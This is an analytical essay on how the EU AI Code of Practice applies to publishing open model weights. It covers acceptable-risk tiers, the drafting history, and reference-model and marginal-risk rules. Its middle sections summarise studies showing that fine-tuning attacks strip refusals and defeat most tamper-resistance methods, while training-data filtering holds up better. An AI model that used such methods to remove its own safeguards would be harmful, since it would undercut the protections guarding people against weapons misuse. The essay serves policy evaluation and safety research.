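The results go into the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must describe all its safeguards, explain how they meet Measure 5.1, and state their limitations. The report also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. The figure with safeguards describes what most misusers of a hosted model will face, but for open weights the fully elicited figure is closer to what a determined misuser can obtain.

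### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider tests how much a model helps with biological weapons and scores it from 0 to 100. Models that score below 60 are in tier 1 and need no particular safeguards. Tier 2 starts at 60. Under the provider's Framework, a model in tier 2 is acceptable only if fewer than 10% of misuse attempts succeed. There is also a tier 3, which the model in this example has not reached.

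The model scores 55. The provider adds a safety margin of 8 points because its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities. The total is 63, so the provider treats the model as tier 2.

If the provider hosts the model, filters and refusals stop most misuse, and testers succeed in 4% of their attempts. Adding a margin of 3 percentage points raises this to 7%, which is below the limit. If the provider publishes the weights, people can fine-tune the refusals away and run the model without filters. The provider therefore uses the success rate without safeguards, which is 70%, and the model fails because this is above the limit.

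The provider then removes the most dangerous biology from the training data and trains a new version. This version scores 40, even after testers try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Adding the margin of 8 gives 48, which is in tier 1, so this risk does not prevent the provider from publishing the weights.

| Release | Capability score with margin | Tier | Misuse success with margin | Result |
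|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 55 + 8 = 63 | 2 | 4% + 3 = 7% | Acceptable |
| Open weights | 55 + 8 = 63 | 2 | 70% + 3 = 73% | Not acceptable |
| Open weights, filtered training data | 40 + 8 = 48 | 1 | No limit in tier 1 | Acceptable |

Many misusers would not know how to remove the safeguards, but a provider can rely on this only if very few misuse attempts use a copy without them. Let *q* be the share of attempts that do. If the other attempts still succeed 4% of the time, the overall success rate in per cent is 70*q* + 4(1 − *q*). After adding the margin of 3, this has to stay below 10, so *q* must be below about 4.5%, or roughly one attempt in 22. A provider would find that hard to show, because one skilled person can remove the refusals and upload the result, and everyone else can then download the altered copy as easily as the original.

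The result also depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 4 points instead of 8, the unfiltered model would come to 59 and fall in tier 1, so the provider could publish it without safeguards. The filtered model would stay in tier 1 unless the margin reached 20. The provider chooses the margin but must justify it in the Model Report, so an AI Office official reading that report should probably check the 8-point margin first.

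Timing also matters because providers filter the data before pre-training, the most expensive stage. If a provider discovers the problem only in its final tests, it may have to repeat pre-training, keep the model on its own servers, or find another way to remove the knowledge.

### Does the Code cap open release?

Neither the AI Act nor the Code contains a rule against publishing the weights of a model above some level of capability. But such a limit seems to follow from four premises:

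1. A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks, with a safety margin, are acceptable.
2. For at least one of these risks, there is a level of capability at which the risk would be unacceptable without effective safeguards.
3. When the weights are public, safeguards count only to the extent that they withstand fine-tuning and other attacks by people who hold the model.
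4. No available safeguard withstands these attacks well enough to make the risk acceptable at that level.

If all four are true, a signatory may not publish the weights of a model that has reached that level, although it might still offer the model through a monitored service.

The rule about acceptable risk is in Measure 4.2, and the premise about safeguards comes from reading Measure 5.1 together with the appendices. Each signatory writes its own criteria for when risk becomes unacceptable. Whether any safeguard is robust enough is an empirical question, and the findings of studies on durable safeguards may change from year to year. The limit would therefore differ between companies and could rise as methods improve.

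It would also apply only to dangerous abilities. A model could be the best in the world at translation, mathematics and most of medicine and still be below the limit for biological weapons. The chapter's recitals encourage methods that reduce a specific risk while preserving useful abilities, and give biosecurity and biomedicine as their example. Cyber offence may be a harder case, since finding a weakness in software takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Removing this skill would also make a model less useful to defenders. Because each risk must be acceptable, a model that passes on biology but fails on cyber offence would still have to stay behind an interface.

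A critic could argue from the text that the chapter treats publishing weights as an ordinary event, even though it applies only to models with systemic risk. Security duties end when the weights are published, evaluators may get their access through publication, and Measure 5.1 describes holding the weights back "initially", which suggests that the provider may publish them later. The critic could add that if the drafters had wanted to prohibit open release above some level, they could have said so, and that companies should not have to infer a prohibition from a glossary entry and three appendices.

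This shows that the Code permits some open releases, but not that it permits all of them. A model can be in the systemic-risk class because of its training compute and still be far below the level at which its help with weapons would be unacceptable. Its provider could move it from a hosted service to a public download, as Measure 5.1 describes. The text is therefore consistent with a limit on open release that most models in the class do not reach.

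Critics can also dispute the step from capability to risk, since a high test score does not mean that somebody will cause a disaster. A person who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and few people want to make one. Appendix 1.3.3 lists the balance between attack and defence as a source of risk, and a published model may help defenders more than attackers. Thousands of small software companies could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their code without sending it to an outside service. On this view, a provider might reasonably set the level at which risk becomes unacceptable far above the abilities of current models, or conclude that for some risks there is no such level.

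I would separate two claims here, though: the general claim that openness is valuable, and the claim that it lowers this particular risk.

Under Measure 4.1, only the claim about risk matters, and benefits as such do not count. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft of the Code, that a strong exchange of evaluation results improves safety across the field. A provider could use an argument like this only if it showed that the exchange reduces the risk from its own model. It could also argue that its release adds little to what other available models can already do, but that is a separate route with its own conditions.

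Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, so here too a signatory that wants to publish can set its tiers high. Defenders of the cap have to concede much of this, but their best answer is that a company can't easily call a level harmless in a downloadable model after declaring it too dangerous for its hosted model without safeguards. The Code therefore limits open release most clearly for companies that also run hosted models and have already written down when those models need safeguards.

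Defenders have their own objection to the lenient reading of Measure 5.1, under which the clause on release strategy excuses open-weight providers from robustness. The measure would then be stricter for companies that can monitor their users than for those that can't, and a provider could avoid the requirement by choosing the form of release that makes misuse hardest to stop. The measure also explicitly mentions fine-tuning attacks. On the lenient reading, it would still cover attacks through hosted fine-tuning services and on stolen weights, but it would be odd to exempt the models most exposed to such attacks.

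They can add that publication is permanent, so an error in the provider's favour matters more. The chapter lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as one of the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk. Its recitals also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

On balance, the conditional argument for a cap is sound. If a model is unacceptable without safeguards under a signatory's own criteria, and fine-tuning removes those safeguards, Measure 4.2 does not allow the signatory to publish the weights. The objections mostly concern where the limit lies and whether any current model has reached it.

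### How the drafts dealt with open weights

The drafting history gives some support to both sides. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues wrote that measures might be "more or less specific and stringent" for some distribution strategies, such as open-sourcing, but left open whether open weights would face stricter or looser rules. They also asked the public how providers could monitor open-weight models after release without major side effects for users, which suggests they did not yet have an answer.

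The same chairs and vice-chairs were more specific in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general purpose AI* dates to 19 December. They wrote that commitments may need adapting to the different tools providers have "where model weights are freely released". The draft also made small concessions. It proposed that larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, but set the target at zero for providers that release only open-source models. Its plan for withdrawing a model from use applied only "where not openly released".

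According to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission presented the next version on 11 March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeated the sentence about freely released weights word for word but dropped all numerical targets, including the concession on research hours. The final chapter omits the sentence.

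Other parts of the text changed as follows between the first two drafts and the final version:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of safeguards | No mention of fine-tuning attacks | No mention of fine-tuning attacks | Must be sufficiently robust, with fine-tuning attacks as an example |
| Skill that testers must match | Best in class | State of the art, and realistic misusers | State of the art, and the misusers in the risk scenario |
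| Comparison in the report on the model | Risk before and after safeguards | Risk with and without safeguards | Risk with safeguards and with the model fully elicited |
| Closed release before open release | Not listed | Listed as an option | Listed as an example |
| Benefits of release | A cost-benefit analysis could justify going ahead | Providers encouraged to consider them | Not part of the acceptance decision |

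All three versions in the table list removable guardrails as a source of risk, so the drafters knew of the problem from the start. After December 2024, they added the requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks. By then they had also removed providers' option to publish a model despite insufficient safeguards if the benefits were large enough.

The text that companies signed ties safeguards to acceptable risk and names the attack to which open weights are most exposed. Its clause on release strategy, in Measure 5.1, may still preserve the idea that open-weight providers have different tools, but the sentence about tools was guidance that the drafters gave themselves, and no signatory agreed to it.

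## Evidence on which safeguards survive fine-tuning

The Code requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust to fine-tuning attacks, so a signatory that wants to publish weights needs evidence that its safeguards meet this standard. Researchers test safeguards by fine-tuning a protected model and checking how it behaves afterwards. Refusal training has consistently failed these tests. Most attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model, or to make the model harder to retrain, have also failed when outsiders attacked them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, though the size of the advantage varies between experiments. Most of the results come from models far smaller than those the Code covers.

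### Refusal training

Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker can reverse it with little training.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing it is.

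After the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, so it already complied with many harmful requests, and it rose to 0.90 afterwards.

Larger models did no better in a preliminary experiment. An attack using only 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93, while the same type of attack had brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

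People can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the harmfulness scores too, with very little loss of ability. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes may therefore make it refuse less.

A high StrongREJECT score shows that a model complies with harmful requests, but its answers may still be of little use to someone who wants to cause harm. The limit on lost ability partly addresses this problem. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B that one attack produced answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%.

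Refusals have proved just as fragile in a much more capable model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion parameters. Before OpenAI published the weights in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a version to comply with unsafe requests, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

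Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, describes a similar result in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Her team evaluated several open-weight models with abilities comparable to those of frontier models and found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack, but this doesn't make refusals more durable.

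### Erasing knowledge and resisting tampering

Other methods aim to change the internal workings of a finished model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge of a chosen subject. One such method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on that subject towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other subjects the same. Circuit breaking similarly redirects the internal activity that harmful text sets off. Tamper-resistance training adds simulated attacks, so that the model learns weights from which an attacker recovers less.

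These methods looked promising around 2024. Their developers often reported that a protected model could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (individual updates of the weights). According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers could confirm resistance to only several hundred steps at best. These testers could vary the attack until it worked, as a real attacker would.

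The best-known tamper-resistance method from that period is TAR, proposed by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's general abilities. Hossain and colleagues then tested a version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers had published. TAR lowered the worst score after an attack from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was about 18% instead of 45%, a loss few providers would accept for so little protection. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

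The same researchers also applied seven published defences, including TAR, to three models each. Four of the defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others sharply reduced the Llama models' general abilities, but harmfulness after the attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

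Some defences helped against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With carefully tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, both defences in this part of the experiment left scores of at least 0.82. Such defences may be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, because it can limit customers to small jobs and check their data, but someone who has the weights has no reason to stop after 64 steps.

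The experiments in *TamperBench* test defences that keep a model refusing, so they provide little evidence about models that never had the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* provides some of the evidence against relying on methods applied after training to remove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no focus on biology, and the protection rapidly disappeared. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

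### Filtering the training data

Developers filter training data by removing documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training, so that an attacker has to supply the material and teach it to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version also used a small language model, but only in the final stage of training, to keep harmless documents that the word list had caught. The filtering needed less than 1% as much computation as the training.

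The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons, so that they didn't have to handle truly dangerous information. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the full set, compared with the 25% expected from chance. They also wrote a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options.

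On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no measurable decline. The researchers then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted all of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training had withstood. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text didn't change their scores on the dangerous subjects.

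A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well if they first received a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when a person could have found the passage with a search engine. But a model may still help that person understand the passage or combine several sources.

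They also ask whether 10,000 steps is enough, and concede that it is not very many in absolute terms. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. The need for data is plausibly a barrier for an amateur working alone, but less of one for a well-funded group, or once someone has assembled and shared such a collection.

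How well filtering works also depends on the type of risk. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic or generally harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up from almost anything. If they are right, then of the Code's four specified risks, filtering is best suited to biological and chemical weapons. Manipulation draws on an understanding of people, which is found throughout ordinary writing, and much of the skill behind cyber-attacks is ordinary programming.

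The results of a later experiment are much less favourable to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most closely related to medicine, up to 20% of the training text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

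They compared this kind of filtering with three alternatives. The first removes individual medical words and word parts instead of whole documents. The second applies RMU to the filtered model after training. The third, their own method, filters the documents and also suppresses medical knowledge during pre-training through a regular training step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

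| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The figures are in millions of fine-tuning tokens, and higher figures mean better protection. In the largest model, suppression increased the fine-tuning required about twentyfold, with little damage to general performance. But the 2.09 million tokens required are still only about a ten-thousandth of that model's training text.

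An attacker needed 0.10 million tokens to undo document filtering in *DETER*, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted about 300 million. But *DETER* measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which partly depends on style and vocabulary that a model can learn quickly, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, which tests specific facts. The target in *DETER* was also fairly low, because a 1-billion-parameter model doesn't learn much medicine even from unfiltered text. Even so, the gap is large enough that a provider shouldn't assume its own filtered model will resist hundreds of millions of tokens. It has to test the model on the ability that matters for its risk scenario.

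It isn't clear how filtering will perform in frontier models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, prefer removing tokens to removing whole documents, which wastes good text because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models. In the table above, however, document filtering became slightly easier to undo as the models grew. Neither trend can be extrapolated with much confidence to a model hundreds of times larger.

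OpenAI had already filtered data for a large model, gpt-oss, with little visible effect. It reused the filters for hazardous material from an earlier model and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. The two performed about equally well on biology. Half a dataset probably still contains most of the important facts, so the result is better evidence about mild filtering than about the thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The two models also differ in other ways, so a developer would have to train the same model twice to isolate the effect of filtering, which is affordable with 6.9 billion parameters but very expensive near the frontier.

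### Testing the worst case

A developer can also use worst-case testing to find out what would happen if every safeguard failed. It fine-tunes its own model to be as dangerous as possible and checks whether the result reaches a risk tier. If the result doesn't, the developer can argue that the model is acceptable even if people remove its refusals.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called High, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could do a lot of further training but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker and using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained one version to excel at biology, with access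 to a web browser, and another to excel at cyber-attacks.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it declined to answer, while the biology version exceeded the estimated expert score of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below High, on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the two models performed about equally on average.

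Training the model for cyber-attacks changed little. It improved slightly on professional hacking challenges, within the margin of error, and remained below o3. In simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps together, it never succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute these results mostly to general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

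A worst-case test gives stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If any of the provider's fine-tuned versions reaches the score at which a tier begins, the model can reach that tier. If none does, someone else might still build a better version. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. A provider therefore needs its best score to be below the tier's threshold by a margin large enough to cover what later modifiers could add.

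There were good reasons to think *m* was small when gpt-oss was released. OpenAI's team had better methods than most attackers, and the model had already gone through extensive training of the same kind, which left little room for easy improvement. Other methods of improving its performance on cyber tasks added at most four percentage points.

But *m* grows as long as people keep the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were simple, and that further pre-training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have brought gains. Someone could later fix all of these. The browser was one of the main reasons the biology version improved, which suggests that better software around a model can raise the risk even if its weights don't change again. Someone modifying the model in 2028 might also have much stronger models to write training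 data and run experiments.

The result also depends on who the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. A well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

A low *c* can also mean that the testers weren't very good. OpenAI could use one of the strongest training teams in the world, but a smaller provider may fine-tune its model badly, get a low score and take this as evidence of safety. An official who reads such a result in a Model Report should look at the testers' budget and methods before the score.

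### Developers' tests of open-weight models in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did a similar study for Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities, internal tests, and pre-release tests by four outside organisations. FAR.AI, a research organisation that includes several of the *TamperBench* researchers, tested for CBRN and cyber risks, and Apollo Research tested for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour.

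Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. This conclusion about added risk doesn't by itself show that the fine-tuned models stayed below a fixed tier, which is what OpenAI claimed for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines also calls the removal of dangerous knowledge through data curation an active research question, not an established solution, which fits the conflicting results on filtering.

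Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Its safety chapter covers biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, and includes tests by two security companies, Gray Swan and Irregular. The headline safety result is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. For open weights, this kind of figure has a flaw that Wallace and colleagues criticise in earlier releases. It describes the model as published, which a determined misuser can modify. The figure is still useful to people who want to build a product on the unmodified model.

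Beam may not fall under the Code's safety duties. Reflection estimates training compute as six operations per token for each parameter used to process that token. With 23.4 billion such parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold in Article 51. Later training also counts, and Beam's included four weeks on more than 10,000 processors, so the total could be considerably higher.

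### What each safeguard could count for

For an open-weight model, a signatory should assume that refusals provide almost no protection against anyone able to fine-tune the model. Refusals still reduce misuse by people who use the model without modifying it, and by customers of companies that host it unchanged. If the risk scenario includes a moderately skilled attacker, the signatory should use the success rate without refusals. In the invented example of the biology model, that rate was 70%, and the limit was 10%.

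Given the example's margin of 3 percentage points, tamper-resistant training would change that result only if it stopped more than nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. No published defence comes close to this against a full-strength attack. A provider could claim some credit if independent testers had tried hard to break its method and failed, but only for attackers no stronger than those testers. Guerra says in the RAND interview that it is unclear whether truly tamper-resistant safeguards will ever exist.

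Filtering can matter more, because it can lower a model's capability score enough to keep it out of a tier. The provider has to measure that score after serious attempts to restore the filtered knowledge, with relevant documents and search tools available to the model. The amount of fine-tuning should match the attacker in the scenario. An attacker with OpenAI's assumed budget could pay $200,000 for data, so a provider that assumes the same attacker can't treat the cost of data as a barrier. It would need to show that suitable data are hard to obtain even with money, or test what an attacker could do with them.

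A good worst-case test can support release without relying on safeguards if the most dangerous version the testers can make scores far below the tier. The support is much weaker if the score is just below, because later improvements could easily bring the model up to the tier. If the fine-tuned version reaches a tier that the signatory accepts only with effective safeguards, neither refusal training nor any published tamper-resistance method would justify releasing the weights.

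## Comparing a new release with models already available

When Thinking Machines released Inkling, it argued that the model was unlikely to add much to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other models and tools. The Safety and Security chapter does not use the term, but it contains two rules that look similar. Under Appendix 2, a signatory can skip some checks if its model is no riskier than a suitable older one. Under Commitment 6, the security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. Neither rule lets a signatory release a model merely because similar ones exist.

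### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 compares two models, one systemic risk at a time. It calls the older one a "safe reference model", for which Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

- It came onto the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for any model on which the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
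- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions:

- After looking for risks in the usual way, the signatory foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks can be light-weight, but they must be state-of-the-art. The signatory may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
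- The signatory knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially higher, and has no other reason to think it is higher.

The signatory must allow a margin wide enough to account for measurement errors and for what it does not know about the reference model. It must also justify the comparison in its Model Report.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, as long as there is no good reason to think it unsafe. Older models are therefore convenient references, but only for new models that are no more capable than they are.

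| Duty | Relief for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Not required for the risk in question |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Not required for the risk in question |
| Updated Model Report at least every six months | Not required if the model has this status for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Not required |
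| Public summary of the Framework | Not required if all the signatory's models have this status |

The chapter does not specify whether a model needs the status for every risk before its provider can skip the public summary of the Model Report. The summary covers the whole assessment, so it would be odd if a favourable comparison on one risk, such as manipulation, were enough.

A signatory comparing its model with one already available must still decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable. It has to identify the risks, test the model, apply its criteria with a safety margin, and give the AI Office its reasons for proceeding. The fact that the reference model passed an earlier assessment is useful evidence, but the signatory may since have changed its risk tiers or learned that its safeguards are weaker than it thought.

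The relief keeps the heaviest duties on companies near the frontier. The chapter's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But the compute threshold does not rise automatically with the frontier, so more companies well behind the leaders will cross it. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls the provision on safer models broad and says it is one reason the Code is so focused on the frontier.

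A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new tests show that it was more dangerous than previously thought. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it had skipped. If the weights are already public, finding a serious problem through external evaluation at that point would be too late. The provider of an open-weight model therefore has good reason to get an external evaluation before release, even if Appendix 2 does not require one.

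### Can a hosted model be the reference for its own open-weight version?

Suppose a company has hosted a model for a year, has assessed its risk as acceptable, and now wants to publish the weights. The two releases have the same abilities, so their benchmark scores are equal. But in comparisons "model" means a single version, so the company must compare the downloadable weights with the hosted service, including its filters.

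For misuse risks, this comparison will usually fail. Fine-tuning a private copy to stop it refusing is a materially different scenario from trying to get past the filters as a customer. Losing the filters and monitoring is also a known difference in safeguards. In the invented biology example, the hosted and open versions had the same capability score, but only the hosted one was acceptable.

The result could be different if the hosted version were acceptable without any safeguards. OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss illustrate how this might work, although they are separate models. OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, early enough for it to be a reference, and the company knows its own model. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to be dangerous in biology beat o3 on only one internal test, by a single point that a signatory could plausibly disregard. But Appendix 2 requires every score to be no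 higher than the reference model's, so it is not enough that the two models scored roughly the same on average in SecureBio's tests.

OpenAI had placed o3 below its High level because of its capabilities, not its filters. Losing the filters therefore matters less than it would for a model that was acceptable only because of them. But people used o3 through a service that OpenAI could monitor, whereas nobody monitors a private copy of gpt-oss. A signatory relying on this comparison would have to show that this difference is not material when neither model gives much help.

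A version can also be acceptable for open release without being similarly safe. The company in the invented example could publish the version trained on filtered data, but everyone who downloads it gets all of its remaining ability. The hosted version has more ability, but its filters block most attempts to misuse it. It isn't obvious which is riskier. If the company can't show that the open version is no riskier than the hosted one, it can still publish it, but it needs external evaluators first.

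Comparing a new hosted model with an existing open-weight one is much easier than the reverse. If the open-weight model has passed its assessment, a hosted copy with the same weights and added filters should normally qualify as similarly safe or safer.

### Can a non-signatory's open model be the reference?

The European Commission's list of signatories does not include Meta or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which publish model weights. A signatory may be able to use a model that one of these companies released before 10 July 2025 as a reference. The signatory can download the weights and run its own tests, but the weights do not show what the training data contained or which safeguards the developer tried to build in. The signatory would still have to show that it knows enough about the model, and widen its margin to cover what it does not know.

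For a model released after that date, the full assessment must be complete and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A company that has not signed the Code has promised neither. There are two possible ways around this:

- The non-signatory could follow the chapter voluntarily and send the AI Office an equivalent report. Appendix 2 does not explicitly require the reference model's provider to be a signatory. But the signatory that wants to use the model would need to know that this had happened, and Model Reports are not normally public in full.
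- The signatory could assess the other company's open model itself and include the results in its own Model Report. The chapter allows one report to cover several models when the assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

The second route seems strained. Commitment 7 describes a report that a signatory writes before placing a model on the market, but here a competitor placed the model on the market. The signatory also could not add safeguards to that model or withhold it if the risks were unacceptable. The most natural reading is that a non-signatory's newer model cannot be a reference unless its own provider has gone through the process.

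The open models that signatories can use as references are therefore mostly those released before July 2025 and later ones from other signatories. A signatory whose new model only matches one that Alibaba published in 2026 cannot rely on that comparison. This makes sense if the reference is meant to show that somebody has checked the risk, which a model's popularity or download count does not show.

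### The exemption from security duties

Under Commitment 6 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a model is exempt from the security duties if it is less capable than at least one model that the public can download. The downloadable model can be of any age and from any provider, and nobody needs to have found it safe. The reason seems to be that a thief gains little by stealing weights when better ones are free.

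A model is exempt when it is less capable than the best model already available for download. Because published weights can't be recalled, this threshold will in practice rise over time and hardly ever fall, so each open release that sets a new record widens the exemption.

Suppose four companies host models with capability scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 (the numbers are invented). If the best open model scores 55, only the model at 50 is exempt from the Code's security duties. An open release at 65 would also exempt the model at 60, and another at 75 would exempt the model at 70. For those two models, the duties would end because a competitor published its weights, even though the companies hosting them did nothing.

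A model can be worse than another at most tasks but better at biology, so a single score oversimplifies the comparison. Commitment 6 does not state which capabilities count. If only overall capability counted, the Code could require no protection for the weights of the model with the most dangerous knowledge of biology. Given the purpose of the chapter, a provider should arguably rely on the exemption only if its model is inferior in every capability relevant to systemic risk.

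The glossary generally uses "model" to mean a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. On a literal reading, a small distilled model outside that class would not trigger the exemption, even if it outperformed the hosted model.

Commitment 6 covers sabotage as well as theft. The measures in Appendix 4 include checking training data for signs of tampering. The existence of a better open model does not protect a hospital that depends on a hosted model someone has tampered with. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity and has no exemption for cases where a better open model exists, so a signatory that dropped all its protections would be taking a legal risk.

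The exemption does not affect whether a company may publish its own weights. If better weights are already available, a leak of the company's weights would probably add little risk. The company needs the argument from marginal risk to conclude from this that publishing them is acceptable.

### The argument from marginal risk

Applied to an open-weight release, the argument has four premises:

1. People can already use another model that is at least as capable of contributing to the harm.
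2. That model is at least as easy to misuse.
3. It will stay available whether or not the new model comes out.
4. Releases that each add a little do not build up to a material increase in risk.

If all four are true, the new release does not materially increase the risk.

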